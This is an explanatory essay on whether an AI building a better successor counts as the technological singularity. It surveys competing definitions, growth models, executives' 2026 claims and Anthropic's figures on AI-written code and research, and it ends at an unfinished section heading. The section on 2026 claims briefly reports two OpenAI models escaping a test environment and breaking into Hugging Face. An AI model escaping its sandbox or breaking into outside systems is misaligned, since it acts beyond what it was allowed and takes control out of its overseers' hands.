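# Whether an AI that builds a more capable successor would mark the singularity

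## What "the singularity" has meant

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history, caused in most versions by the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. In July 2026 the heads of two AI companies said, not for the first time, that it had started. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," and Elon Musk posted much the same on X.

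Reporters explained what that meant in different ways. ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), described a threshold past which the technology can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described AI that surpasses humans. These are separate claims, because a program could improve itself and still be worse than people at most things. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) said that nobody was arguing from a shared definition because none exists. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the chief executives had defined the term. Anyone who wants to check such a claim first has to choose one of the many meanings the term has acquired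 over seventy years.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Accounts of the term usually start with Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about accelerating technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's, but it is Ulam's summary, and he does not record which of them chose the word. The sentence concerns the acceleration of technology in general and of changes in how people live, and does not mention thinking machines.

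In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's argument depends heavily on starting with a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that Good never called the result a singularity.

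Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word to machine intelligence. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes his 1983 essay, where he wrote that when we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Vinge gave the definition that most people cite in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993): "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with animals, which often adapt no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what ifs" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds, he argued, would be as different from us as we are from other animals, and we could not foresee what they would do.

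Vinge described four routes to that point, only one of which was a stand-alone AI. The others were large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

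Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, moved the emphasis back to speed. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He bases this on trends, estimating that the rate at which people change their basic technical approaches doubles every decade and that the power of information technology doubles about every year. Unlike Good, who expected machines to leave people behind, Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology.

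### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007 writers were using these ideas interchangeably, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that the result was "Singularity paste". He separated three schools, each with a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim" (Yudkowsky 2007).

- **Accelerating change** (Kurzweil). The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which one can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.
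- **Event horizon** (Vinge). Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before it. On the strong version, nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, so that future is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence explosion** (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction: each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence arrives.

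The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Someone who extends that trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable, and is assuming that much faster minds would leave the pace of chip-making unchanged. Using a smooth curve to predict when AI will arrive is consistent with the other two schools, but using it to describe the decades afterwards is not.

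In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a longer list of nine meanings found in the literature. They can be grouped fairly well by whether they refer to an event, a rate of growth or a limit on foresight.

| What the word names | Meaning | Associated with |
|---|---|---|
| An event | Superintelligence emerges | Singularity Institute |
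| An event | Phase transition: society or life shifts to a new form of organisation | Turchin, Heylighen |
| An event | Complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Sornette, West |
| A rate of growth | Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil, Smart |
| A rate of growth | Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Flake |
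| A rate of growth | Intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Good, Yudkowsky |
| A rate of growth | Inflexion point: growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | Modis |
| A rate of growth | Infinite progress: some rate of progress goes to infinity in a finite time | Few, if any |
| A limit on foresight | Prediction horizon: nobody can forecast past a certain point | Vinge |

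Some of these placings are debatable. An intelligence explosion also involves an event, since a particular machine would have to set it off, but it counts as an explosion because of the speed of what follows. The inflexion point differs from the other meanings because, under that definition, the singularity may already have happened. D. J. LePoire, whom Sandberg cites, fitted such a curve to the progress of physics and got a midpoint of 1925. Yudkowsky rejected the definition, arguing that nothing follows from it.

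The grouping matters because each kind of claim needs different evidence. A single well-documented case could settle whether an event has happened. A claim about a rate needs measurements over time, and one impressive product launch provides only one data point. A limit on foresight is the hardest to test. Human experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting even without a singularity, as Sandberg observes, so failed predictions would be very weak evidence of such a limit.

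People who agree on what "the singularity" means can still disagree about its scale and speed. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity*, distinguishes a local singularity, in which one system or small group takes off, from a global one that involves the whole economy. Vinge (2005) distinguishes a soft takeoff, which takes years and may leave people disagreeing about when it began, from a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours.

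At least one paper has tried to recombine these meanings. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century include acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Kurzweil's account meets this demanding standard only loosely, because he writes that mathematically there is no discontinuity, and that the change will merely look like a break to people with our present limitations.

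### What is supposed to be growing

A rate of growth has to be the rate of something. Writers on the singularity have had at least three quantities in mind.

Information is the data that the world stores, sends or computes, and in some uses what the world knows. Production is the goods and services that an economy makes. The usual worldwide measure is gross world product, the total value of a year's output corrected for inflation. Intelligence, the hardest of the three to measure, is roughly the range and difficulty of the problems that a person or machine can solve. A navigation app that can already find the shortest road gains a little intelligence when it can also work out how to avoid traffic.

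Information, production and intelligence can each grow without the others. Two thousand photographs do not make a family richer, and an app may save its user ten minutes that the user then spends watching television. Good's argument is only about intelligence, while Kurzweil claims that everything is accelerating, "from the amount of human knowledge to the size of the economy". Vinge's glut of technical riches is a world in which information and production have grown enormously but superhuman intelligence has not appeared, and he would not have called it a singularity.

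### Three ways to grow

Growth is exponential when the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, stays constant. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double every few days on a lake. They cover less than 1 per cent of the water when the lake's owner decides it is safe to go on holiday. The doubling time stays the same while the owner is away, and after seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, the lily pads cover the whole lake and the fish are dead.

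Super-exponential growth is faster than exponential growth because its doubling time keeps shrinking. If the doubling time shrinks quickly enough, the quantity doubles infinitely many times in a limited period and goes to infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee one, though. For example, three quantities could all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10. The first keeps doubling every ten years. The second takes ten years for its first doubling, ten divided by two for its second, ten divided by three for its third, and so on. The third takes half as long for each doubling as for the one before.

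| Size reached | Exponential | Super-exponential, but always finite | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 4 | year 20 | year 15 | year 15 |
| 8 | year 30 | year 18.3 | year 17.5 |
| 16 | year 40 | year 20.8 | year 18.75 |
| 1,024 | year 100 | year 29.3 | year 19.98 |
| About 1 million | year 200 | year 36.0 | year 19.99998 |
| Infinity | never | never | year 20 |

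The last two columns are identical for the first two doublings. An observer in year 15 could see that growth was speeding up but could not tell from the record whether it would become infinite in five years or never.

The first and last columns both come from one equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the quantity, dA/dt is its growth rate at a given moment, and k is a constant. The returns exponent, r, expresses how strongly A feeds its own growth. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so A reaches infinity in a finite time. The last column has r = 2, but r = 1.1 is enough for this to happen. Each doubling then takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, and a quantity that first doubles in ten years reaches infinity after about 150. According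 to Sandberg, the most solid finding of the whole literature is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, whether the model concerns economics, information or the size of a system.

The middle column sits near the border between the two. Sandberg summarises work on that border by the roboticist Hans Moravec. If dA/dt equals A times (1 + log A), A grows double exponentially but is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, A becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil's model gives double exponential growth. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, he said that an exponent above 1 was hard to justify in theory and that infinite information was too unlikely to accept. Sandberg questions this result because the model assumes that computing resources grow along a fixed exponential, whatever happens to knowledge. If more knowledge also meant more computing, which seems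 plausible, the equations would have a finite-time singularity.

Almost nobody who uses such equations expects a real quantity to reach infinity, though some papers build infinity into the definition of the singularity. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes it as a hypothetical scenario of "infinite progress in finite time". *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) calls that the strong singularity, as distinct from a weak one in which machine intelligence merely exceeds ours, and accepts that various limits could stop the trend. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also defines an AI singularity as capability going to infinity at a finite date, then looks for measurable limits, such as those on electric power and bandwidth, that would prevent it.

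Sandberg could name only one possible believer in the literal version, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory concerns the last moments of a collapsing universe. Sandberg himself thinks that an infinity in a growth model, like those in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, marks where the theory stops applying. He expects some factor that the model leaves out to matter before the predicted date. Vinge had similarly defended the word by saying that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". *The Singularity May Never Be Near* objects that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, but this is a criticism of the name more than of the forecast.

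In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve like the one in the last column to world population. Their paper's title included the date on which the curve reaches infinity, Friday 13 November 2026. The curve matched the historical record well, but the population stopped following it from about 1970, more than half a century before that date.

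## Deciding whether one successor is enough

A successor AI is a new AI system, or a new version of an old one, that an earlier AI helped to design, build or train. Some people hold that the singularity arrives when an AI builds a successor more capable than itself. They treat that step as sufficient, meaning that nothing else has to happen. A different claim is that the step is necessary, meaning that no singularity can happen without it. Most of the meanings of "singularity" that Sandberg collected support neither claim.

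Building one more capable successor is enough only if the singularity is defined as that step. If it is defined as an intelligence explosion, the step is necessary but not sufficient, because an explosion is a long series of such steps at a rising pace. If it is defined as the arrival of superintelligence, the step is neither necessary nor sufficient. Human engineers might build a superintelligent machine directly, three of Vinge's four routes do not require a stand-alone AI, and a more capable successor might not be superintelligent. The step is also neither necessary nor sufficient if the singularity is defined as a jump in economic growth. Growth might speed up while people still design every machine, or continue as before while one laboratory's AI improves itself.

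### Good's condition is stricter than it looks

People who think one successor is enough often cite Good. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* credits him with the idea that the singularity comes once a machine can design an improved version of itself. But Good's machine must first outdo every human at every intellectual activity.

If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it should be able to design something better than itself, since it is the best that people could design. This reasoning doesn't apply to a weaker AI. If a program that is worse than human engineers at most of their job finds a way to make itself 2 per cent more accurate, the new version is still worse than the engineers. There is no reason to expect it to find the next 2 per cent without them.

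Even for Good's own machine, this reasoning establishes only the first successor. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that many people have since disputed the conclusion Good called unquestionable. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the premise it requires, the "proportionality thesis": within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If each gain instead yielded half as large a gain in the next machine, a first improvement of 10 points would lead to one of 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total would never pass 20, so there would be no explosion even though every machine built a better successor.

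In one respect, Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than an intelligence explosion requires. A machine that beat people only at AI research, and was hopeless at law or poetry, might still keep the process of building better successors going without human help. It would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, though one of its descendants might be. Someone can reasonably expect such a machine to start an explosion, but they need an argument other than Good's.

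### The case for counting the event

The event definition is attractive mainly because somebody can check it. Shivam says a system either is improving its successor without human direction or isn't, but the human share of the work can be anything from nearly all to nothing, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. "More capable" also needs a measure. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, argue that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb. A successor might be better than its builder at mathematics and worse at following instructions. The definition can be checked properly only if someone lists the tasks and the human help allowed before the attempt.

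Treating one successor as enough also picks out the moment when AI research stops needing people. Hoque (2026), in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, points out that people currently set the goals, grant the tools and computing power, judge the results and authorise the changes, and that without them the improvement stops. Once an AI could do all of that, the amount of AI research would depend on the supply of computers instead of the supply of researchers. That would be an important change even if the first successor were only slightly better.

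Economists can measure a year's output only after the year is over, and a hard takeoff of the kind Vinge described might take less than 100 hours. A government that waited for the growth figures would be too late. This is a good reason to watch AI research closely, but it does not show that a single successor is the right thing to watch for. TechCentral reports that in June 2026 the AI company Anthropic called on labs to agree on a verifiable way to slow or pause development if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. The following month, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies asked governments to prepare for much the same situation. Both groups wanted an early warning, and both chose a rate as the trigger. A lab can also track the growth of AI capability without waiting for the economy to respond.

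### The case for counting growth

Yudkowsky introduces the problem with the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in Chicago in December 1942. He says he chose it as a simpler process to start with, not as an argument by analogy. The important number is k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off, until k passed 1 and the count kept climbing. At a k of only 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down.

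The neutron count in Fermi's pile rose several times before the chain reaction became self-sustaining, and someone who had only the graph, and no theory of neutrons, could have taken any of those rises for its start. Similarly, an AI building one better successor doesn't show that self-sustaining improvement has begun unless somebody knows how much improvement the successor can pass on. Fermi could calculate the neutron multiplication factor, k, beforehand because he understood uranium, but Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands thinking well enough to make the equivalent calculation for AI.

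The pile also shows why the time between generations matters. Uranium atoms release most of their neutrons at once, as prompt neutrons, but about 0.6 per cent arrive late, and those late neutrons kept the growth slow enough to control. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, two AIs could build equally good successors but start processes that run at very different speeds. An AI that can improve itself by rewriting its software is like a pile running on prompt neutrons, whereas one that needs a new chip factory for each improvement has to wait for the factory to be built.

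Yudkowsky describes three outcomes:

- In an **intelligence fizzle**, k is below 1. Machines as able as von Neumann may exist, but they achieve little more than people do, cost more to make, and leave life much as it was for centuries.
- In an **intelligence combustion**, k is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the economy's thinking, and world output ends up doubling every month to every year.
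- In an **intelligence explosion**, k is well above 1 even for quick improvements. The first system to get lasting returns from improving itself soon leaves everyone behind.

An AI can build a somewhat better AI in all three, so we can't tell from a first successor which of them is under way. This seems to restate the problem of the levelling graph, but it matters in practice. If someone declares the singularity at the first successor, the world may then stay the same for centuries.

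The other argument for growth definitions is that people care about the singularity because of what it would do to the world. Marcus argues partly along these lines when he says that employers are quietly rehiring people they had meant to replace with AI, and that the promised age of abundance has not come. Those observations count against a singularity in production, but they have little bearing on whether an AI has built its successor, since that could happen in a lab while firms elsewhere were still hiring.

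Yudkowsky insists that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic or technological speed-up, although people often call both a singularity. His example of a speed-up is a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains. Since anyone with a computer can then add a skilled worker, the economy doubles within months. None of those workers has to be smarter than a living person, and the model does not cover whether any of them could invent something smarter. Conversely, an explosion that began with one system rewriting its own software might go far before it visibly affected economic output. Evidence for either thesis supports the other only when combined with an argument about how intelligence affects production.

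### One machine or many

The idea of an AI building its successor suggests a single builder. In Sandberg's terms, Yudkowsky's "explosion" is local, because one system pulls ahead of everyone else, while Yudkowsky's "combustion" is global. Yudkowsky tentatively credits Hanson with the reasoning behind combustion, which is that one AI is tiny beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so for some time most progress in AI will come from the rest of the world's work rather than from any one AI's work on itself. If that is right, the first time an AI builds a better successor will be a fairly minor event.

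Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, question whether there will be a single builder. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person, may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. They expect the next intelligence explosion to be social, as they think earlier major transitions in life on Earth were. If hundreds of agents and people each contributed a piece, nobody could say which AI had built the new one. The event definition still works if a group can count as the builder, and Yudkowsky writes of "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups. But someone would still have to decide how many of the group's members could be human. A growth definition avoids this question because it doesn't depend on who did the work.

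### Asking for three things at once

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, combines the event and growth definitions by requiring acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Eden and several colleagues did not list superintelligence in their 2013 definition, because they thought the rest of their account already implied it.

One successor does not establish any of these features. Acceleration means that the second step is quicker or larger than the first, so showing it takes at least three generations of AI. A successor that is only slightly better need not be superintelligent. A discontinuity has to be a turning point in human history beyond which people cannot foresee events, and a new model in a laboratory may not change history. Eden does not require an AI successor, since he also recognises a singularity in which people become superintelligent by merging with technology.

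Discontinuity is the weakest of the three features. Eden allows it to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and a break spread over decades is hard to tell from fast, smooth growth. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, arguing that superintelligence need not matter more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier leaps in complexity. Eden therefore counts him as a critic of the singularity, although a definition based on acceleration alone would make him a supporter.

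### Four cases

The definitions are easier to compare on particular cases. In each of the following cases, no machine surpasses people at everything and nothing else unusual is happening.

| Is it the singularity if it means … | An AI tunes a small model | An AI does a quarter of a lab's research under supervision | An AI builds a better successor alone, then progress stalls | World output doubles in a year, but people design every AI |
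|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI building a better AI by itself | No | No | **Yes** | No |
| Superintelligence, including Good's machine | No | No | No | No |
| Intelligence explosion | No | Not yet | No | No |
| Self-improving technology | Yes, slightly | Yes | Yes, briefly | Yes |
| Accelerating change | No | Too early to tell | No | **Yes** |
| A jump in economic growth | No | No | No | **Yes** |
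| Phase transition in society | No | No | No | Probably |
| Complexity disaster | No | No | No | Only if a crisis follows |
| Inflexion point | No | No | **Yes, at the stall** | No |
| Infinite progress | No | No | No | No |
| Prediction horizon | No | No | No | Not for Vinge, who required superhuman minds |
| Eden's three features together | No | No | No | No, without superintelligence |

Tuning a small model is the easiest case to exaggerate. An AI has improved another AI, but the result is still weaker than the AI that did the tuning. Only the definition based on self-improving technology counts this case, and it counts the other three as well. That definition is of little use for dating the singularity, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades.

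The supervised lab is the hardest case, because the answer depends on whether the AI's share of the work rises. If the AI does a quarter of the work and takes up none of the staff's time, the staff can finish the rest in three quarters of the original time, which makes the lab a third faster. Time spent on supervision reduces the gain. If the AI's share stays at a quarter, the speed-up happens once and growth then continues at the new pace, so the AI is just a useful tool. If the share rises to half, the lab runs at twice its original speed, and at 90 per cent it runs at ten times, so a rising share could be the beginning of an explosion.

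The last two cases show how much the definitions differ. The stalled successor satisfies the event definition but only one of the growth definitions, self-improving technology, unless one adopts Modis's view that the singularity is the point where growth begins to slow. Doubling world output in a year is an enormous change, since an economy growing by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, but it involves no AI builder and, on Vinge's view, is not a singularity.

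### What people claimed in 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, ended a Google event in May 2026 by saying that we were in "the foothills of the singularity". Hours later, unlike most of the executives, he defined the term. According to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he takes it to mean "the era that we're in". The two statements do not fit together well, since "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead. But both describe a period, and La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* reports that he does not expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly, so one successor would not settle for him whether the singularity had begun.

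On 22 July, Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent advances in AI, including an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In Morse's podcast episode *Sam Altman* (2026), released three days later, Altman said that OpenAI was now in the moment its founders used to joke about over lunch. TechCentral reported that Musk "agreed", but he wrote his post before the episode came out, so he was not replying to it. ABC News explained Altman's remark by saying that AI had learned to improve itself, but that explanation does not appear in the words it quoted from him.

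Altman's remark was also less new than the headlines suggested. He had already written in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He described the singularity as something that "happens bit by bit", along a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks that way from every point, so its shape cannot show that the singularity began in 2025 rather than a century earlier or later. "Event horizon" is also an odd term to use, since in Vinge's sense nobody can see past it, and Altman went on to forecast AI with novel insights for 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks for 2027.

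Altman's essay is more careful about self-improvement. He wrote that AI tools were helping researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code autonomously. So he was not claiming a singularity in 2025 under the event definition. The July remarks that reporters quoted include no claim that this had changed.

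Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point. Asked whether the singularity had arrived, he answered, "No, and nor does Altman". Shivam reports that Russell noted Altman expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. That is a strong objection if the singularity means AI taking over AI research. But Altman's essay uses the word for a gradual process that has already begun, and in that sense he can consistently say that the singularity has started and that AI will reach that share of the research only by 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, rejected this looser meaning: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

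The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure that anyone could tell whether the singularity had happened. The Week reports that he compared it to falling into a black hole, where someone can cross the event horizon and notice no change. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current AI cannot keep learning from experience and is like a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. If he is right about the black hole, ordinary daily life is weak evidence that the singularity has not happened and no evidence that it has.

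Unlike the executives, Marcus went through several definitions. He wrote that people can still switch AI off, have not merged with it, and can still see some way into the future. To test for Good's machine, he listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and judged that current systems could manage at most two. The claim therefore fails under Good's definition. But Marcus did not examine whether AI was speeding up the development of AI, which is what many people who agreed with Altman had in mind.

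Others disagreed about what the Hugging Face break-in proved. James Barrat, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman and thought it showed that AI had escaped human control. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that this had not happened. Good's argument doesn't depend on either condition, because a lab could start the intelligence explosion by giving an obedient machine the goal of building a better one.

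The clearest disagreement is between two South African experts questioned by TechCentral. Both named recursive self-improvement as the test. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at the firm Bridge Capital, said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would design and write the next version of itself, with people overseeing only "at the edges", and concluded that "We are now in the singularity". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, would not say so with confidence.

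Sidley's and Rosman's tests are less alike than they sound. Sidley's test is an event that he expects in the future, though he says its result is already here. Rosman's test concerns speed. He requires AI to improve itself so rapidly that people struggle to predict, understand or control technological progress. He would call AI that materially accelerated the creation of better AI "an important step" towards the singularity. So even if the next Claude turned out as Sidley predicts, Rosman could still say the singularity had not arrived. TechCentral adds that writing most of a company's code is not the same as designing a successor, which also involves choosing its architecture and training data, testing it and making it behave as intended. Rosman expects much of the evidence about who does that work to stay inside the companies, so outsiders will depend partly on what the companies disclose.

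## Checking whether an AI built its successor

During 2026, companies disclosed a good deal about who does that work. Their figures mean little without knowing roughly how a laboratory makes a model, because an AI can do most of one job and none of another.

### How a laboratory makes a new model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To build one, staff first choose research directions, deciding, for example, whether to spend the next six months on better data or on a new way of rewarding correct answers. They then design, run and interpret experiments on small models before trying ideas at full size, because a full-size training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Meanwhile, engineers write the code that splits the calculation among the chips and recovers when some fail, and other staff gather text, code and practice problems.

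Training has two main parts. In pre-training, the lab adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts its training text well. In post-training, the lab uses worked examples and rewards for good answers to teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Staff then evaluate the result and decide whether to release it, and they often go back to an earlier stage. The lab also has to buy or rent the chips for all this work, house them and supply them with power.

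*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone claiming autonomous self-improvement has to specify how much people were involved and where. For each stage, they have to say who set the goal, who did the work and who judged the result.

| Stage | Evidence that an AI did it | Easily mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing research directions | It picked the problems and the lab followed its choice | It suggested ideas and staff picked among them |
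| Designing and running experiments | It proposed the hypothesis, ran the test and interpreted the result | It ran a test that a person had specified |
| Writing code | It worked out what the code had to do, then wrote it | It wrote code to an engineer's design |
| Gathering data | It identified what the model lacked and found or made the data | It filtered a collection that staff had chosen |
| Training | It set up and ran the full-size training run | It tuned a small model |
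| Evaluation | It chose the tests and decided whether the model was good enough | It marked answers to tests that people wrote |
| Obtaining chips | It designed or acquired them | It made better use of chips the company already had |

### Why companies count differently

Mint reported in September 2026 that leading AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only AI that improves them fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement began long ago under the loose definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Mint that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses a broad definition, under which AI only has to facilitate the research that leads to better AI. Anthropic uses the strict definition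 in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, where the term means an AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

Elon Musk said in March that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", then added that the process was not yet fully automated. Two companies with identical practices could therefore truthfully make opposite announcements about whether an AI built its successor.

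The "self" in "self-improvement" is also ambiguous. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) explains that researchers who work on software agents now use the term for loops that improve the prompts, tools or memory around a model without changing the model itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts them by the kind of improvement and by how independently of people the loop runs.

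Some researchers use a scale instead of a yes-or-no question. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three levels that Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. A program at the first level changes its own code but does not necessarily get better, as with some computer viruses. At the second level, it gets better within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. At the third, it improves its ability to improve, and no deployed system has convincingly reached this level.

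Duan and colleagues, a team in China, posted a five-level scale on 10 September 2026 in a paper about "the last AI built by humans". According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people still lead development at the lower levels, and the AI carries out improvements. At higher levels, the AI increasingly identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them. At Level 5, it also improves the process it uses to improve. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that people might still have to check whether each round of improvement brought a real gain, and that the computing might cost more than the gain was worth.

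Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. If she is right, the event definition does not give the singularity a clear date.

### What Anthropic reported in June 2026

Anthropic divides building a model into engineering (code, infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next). Its evidence is strongest for engineering. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

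Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of eight times as much code, the remaining 20 per cent would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024, yet engineers are probably not writing more by hand than before. Anthropic says its method misses some of Claude's code, and that the remainder includes code other programs generated automatically. Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do, and Anthropic says engineers still direct and review the work.

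In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report. A poll like this measures what staff believe about their output, and higher output does not necessarily lead to a better model.

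Three other results concern research. In the first, Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code. But the 52-times figure depends on how much room for improvement that code left, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. People also chose the task and the measure of success.

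In the second, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 per cent and designed every experiment themselves.

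However, the agents used 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week would have had about 80. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The project is good evidence that AI can run a research project once somebody has defined success, but weak evidence that its findings will improve a frontier model.

The third result comes closest to testing judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. With 129 cases, chance alone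 could move the Mythos Preview figure by about eight points either way.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem than chance, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human's decision could have been better. In 127 other cases where the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The test suggests that newer models avoid more of the wrong turns that people take, which is useful progress, but it does not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

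### What the labs disclosed in the autumn

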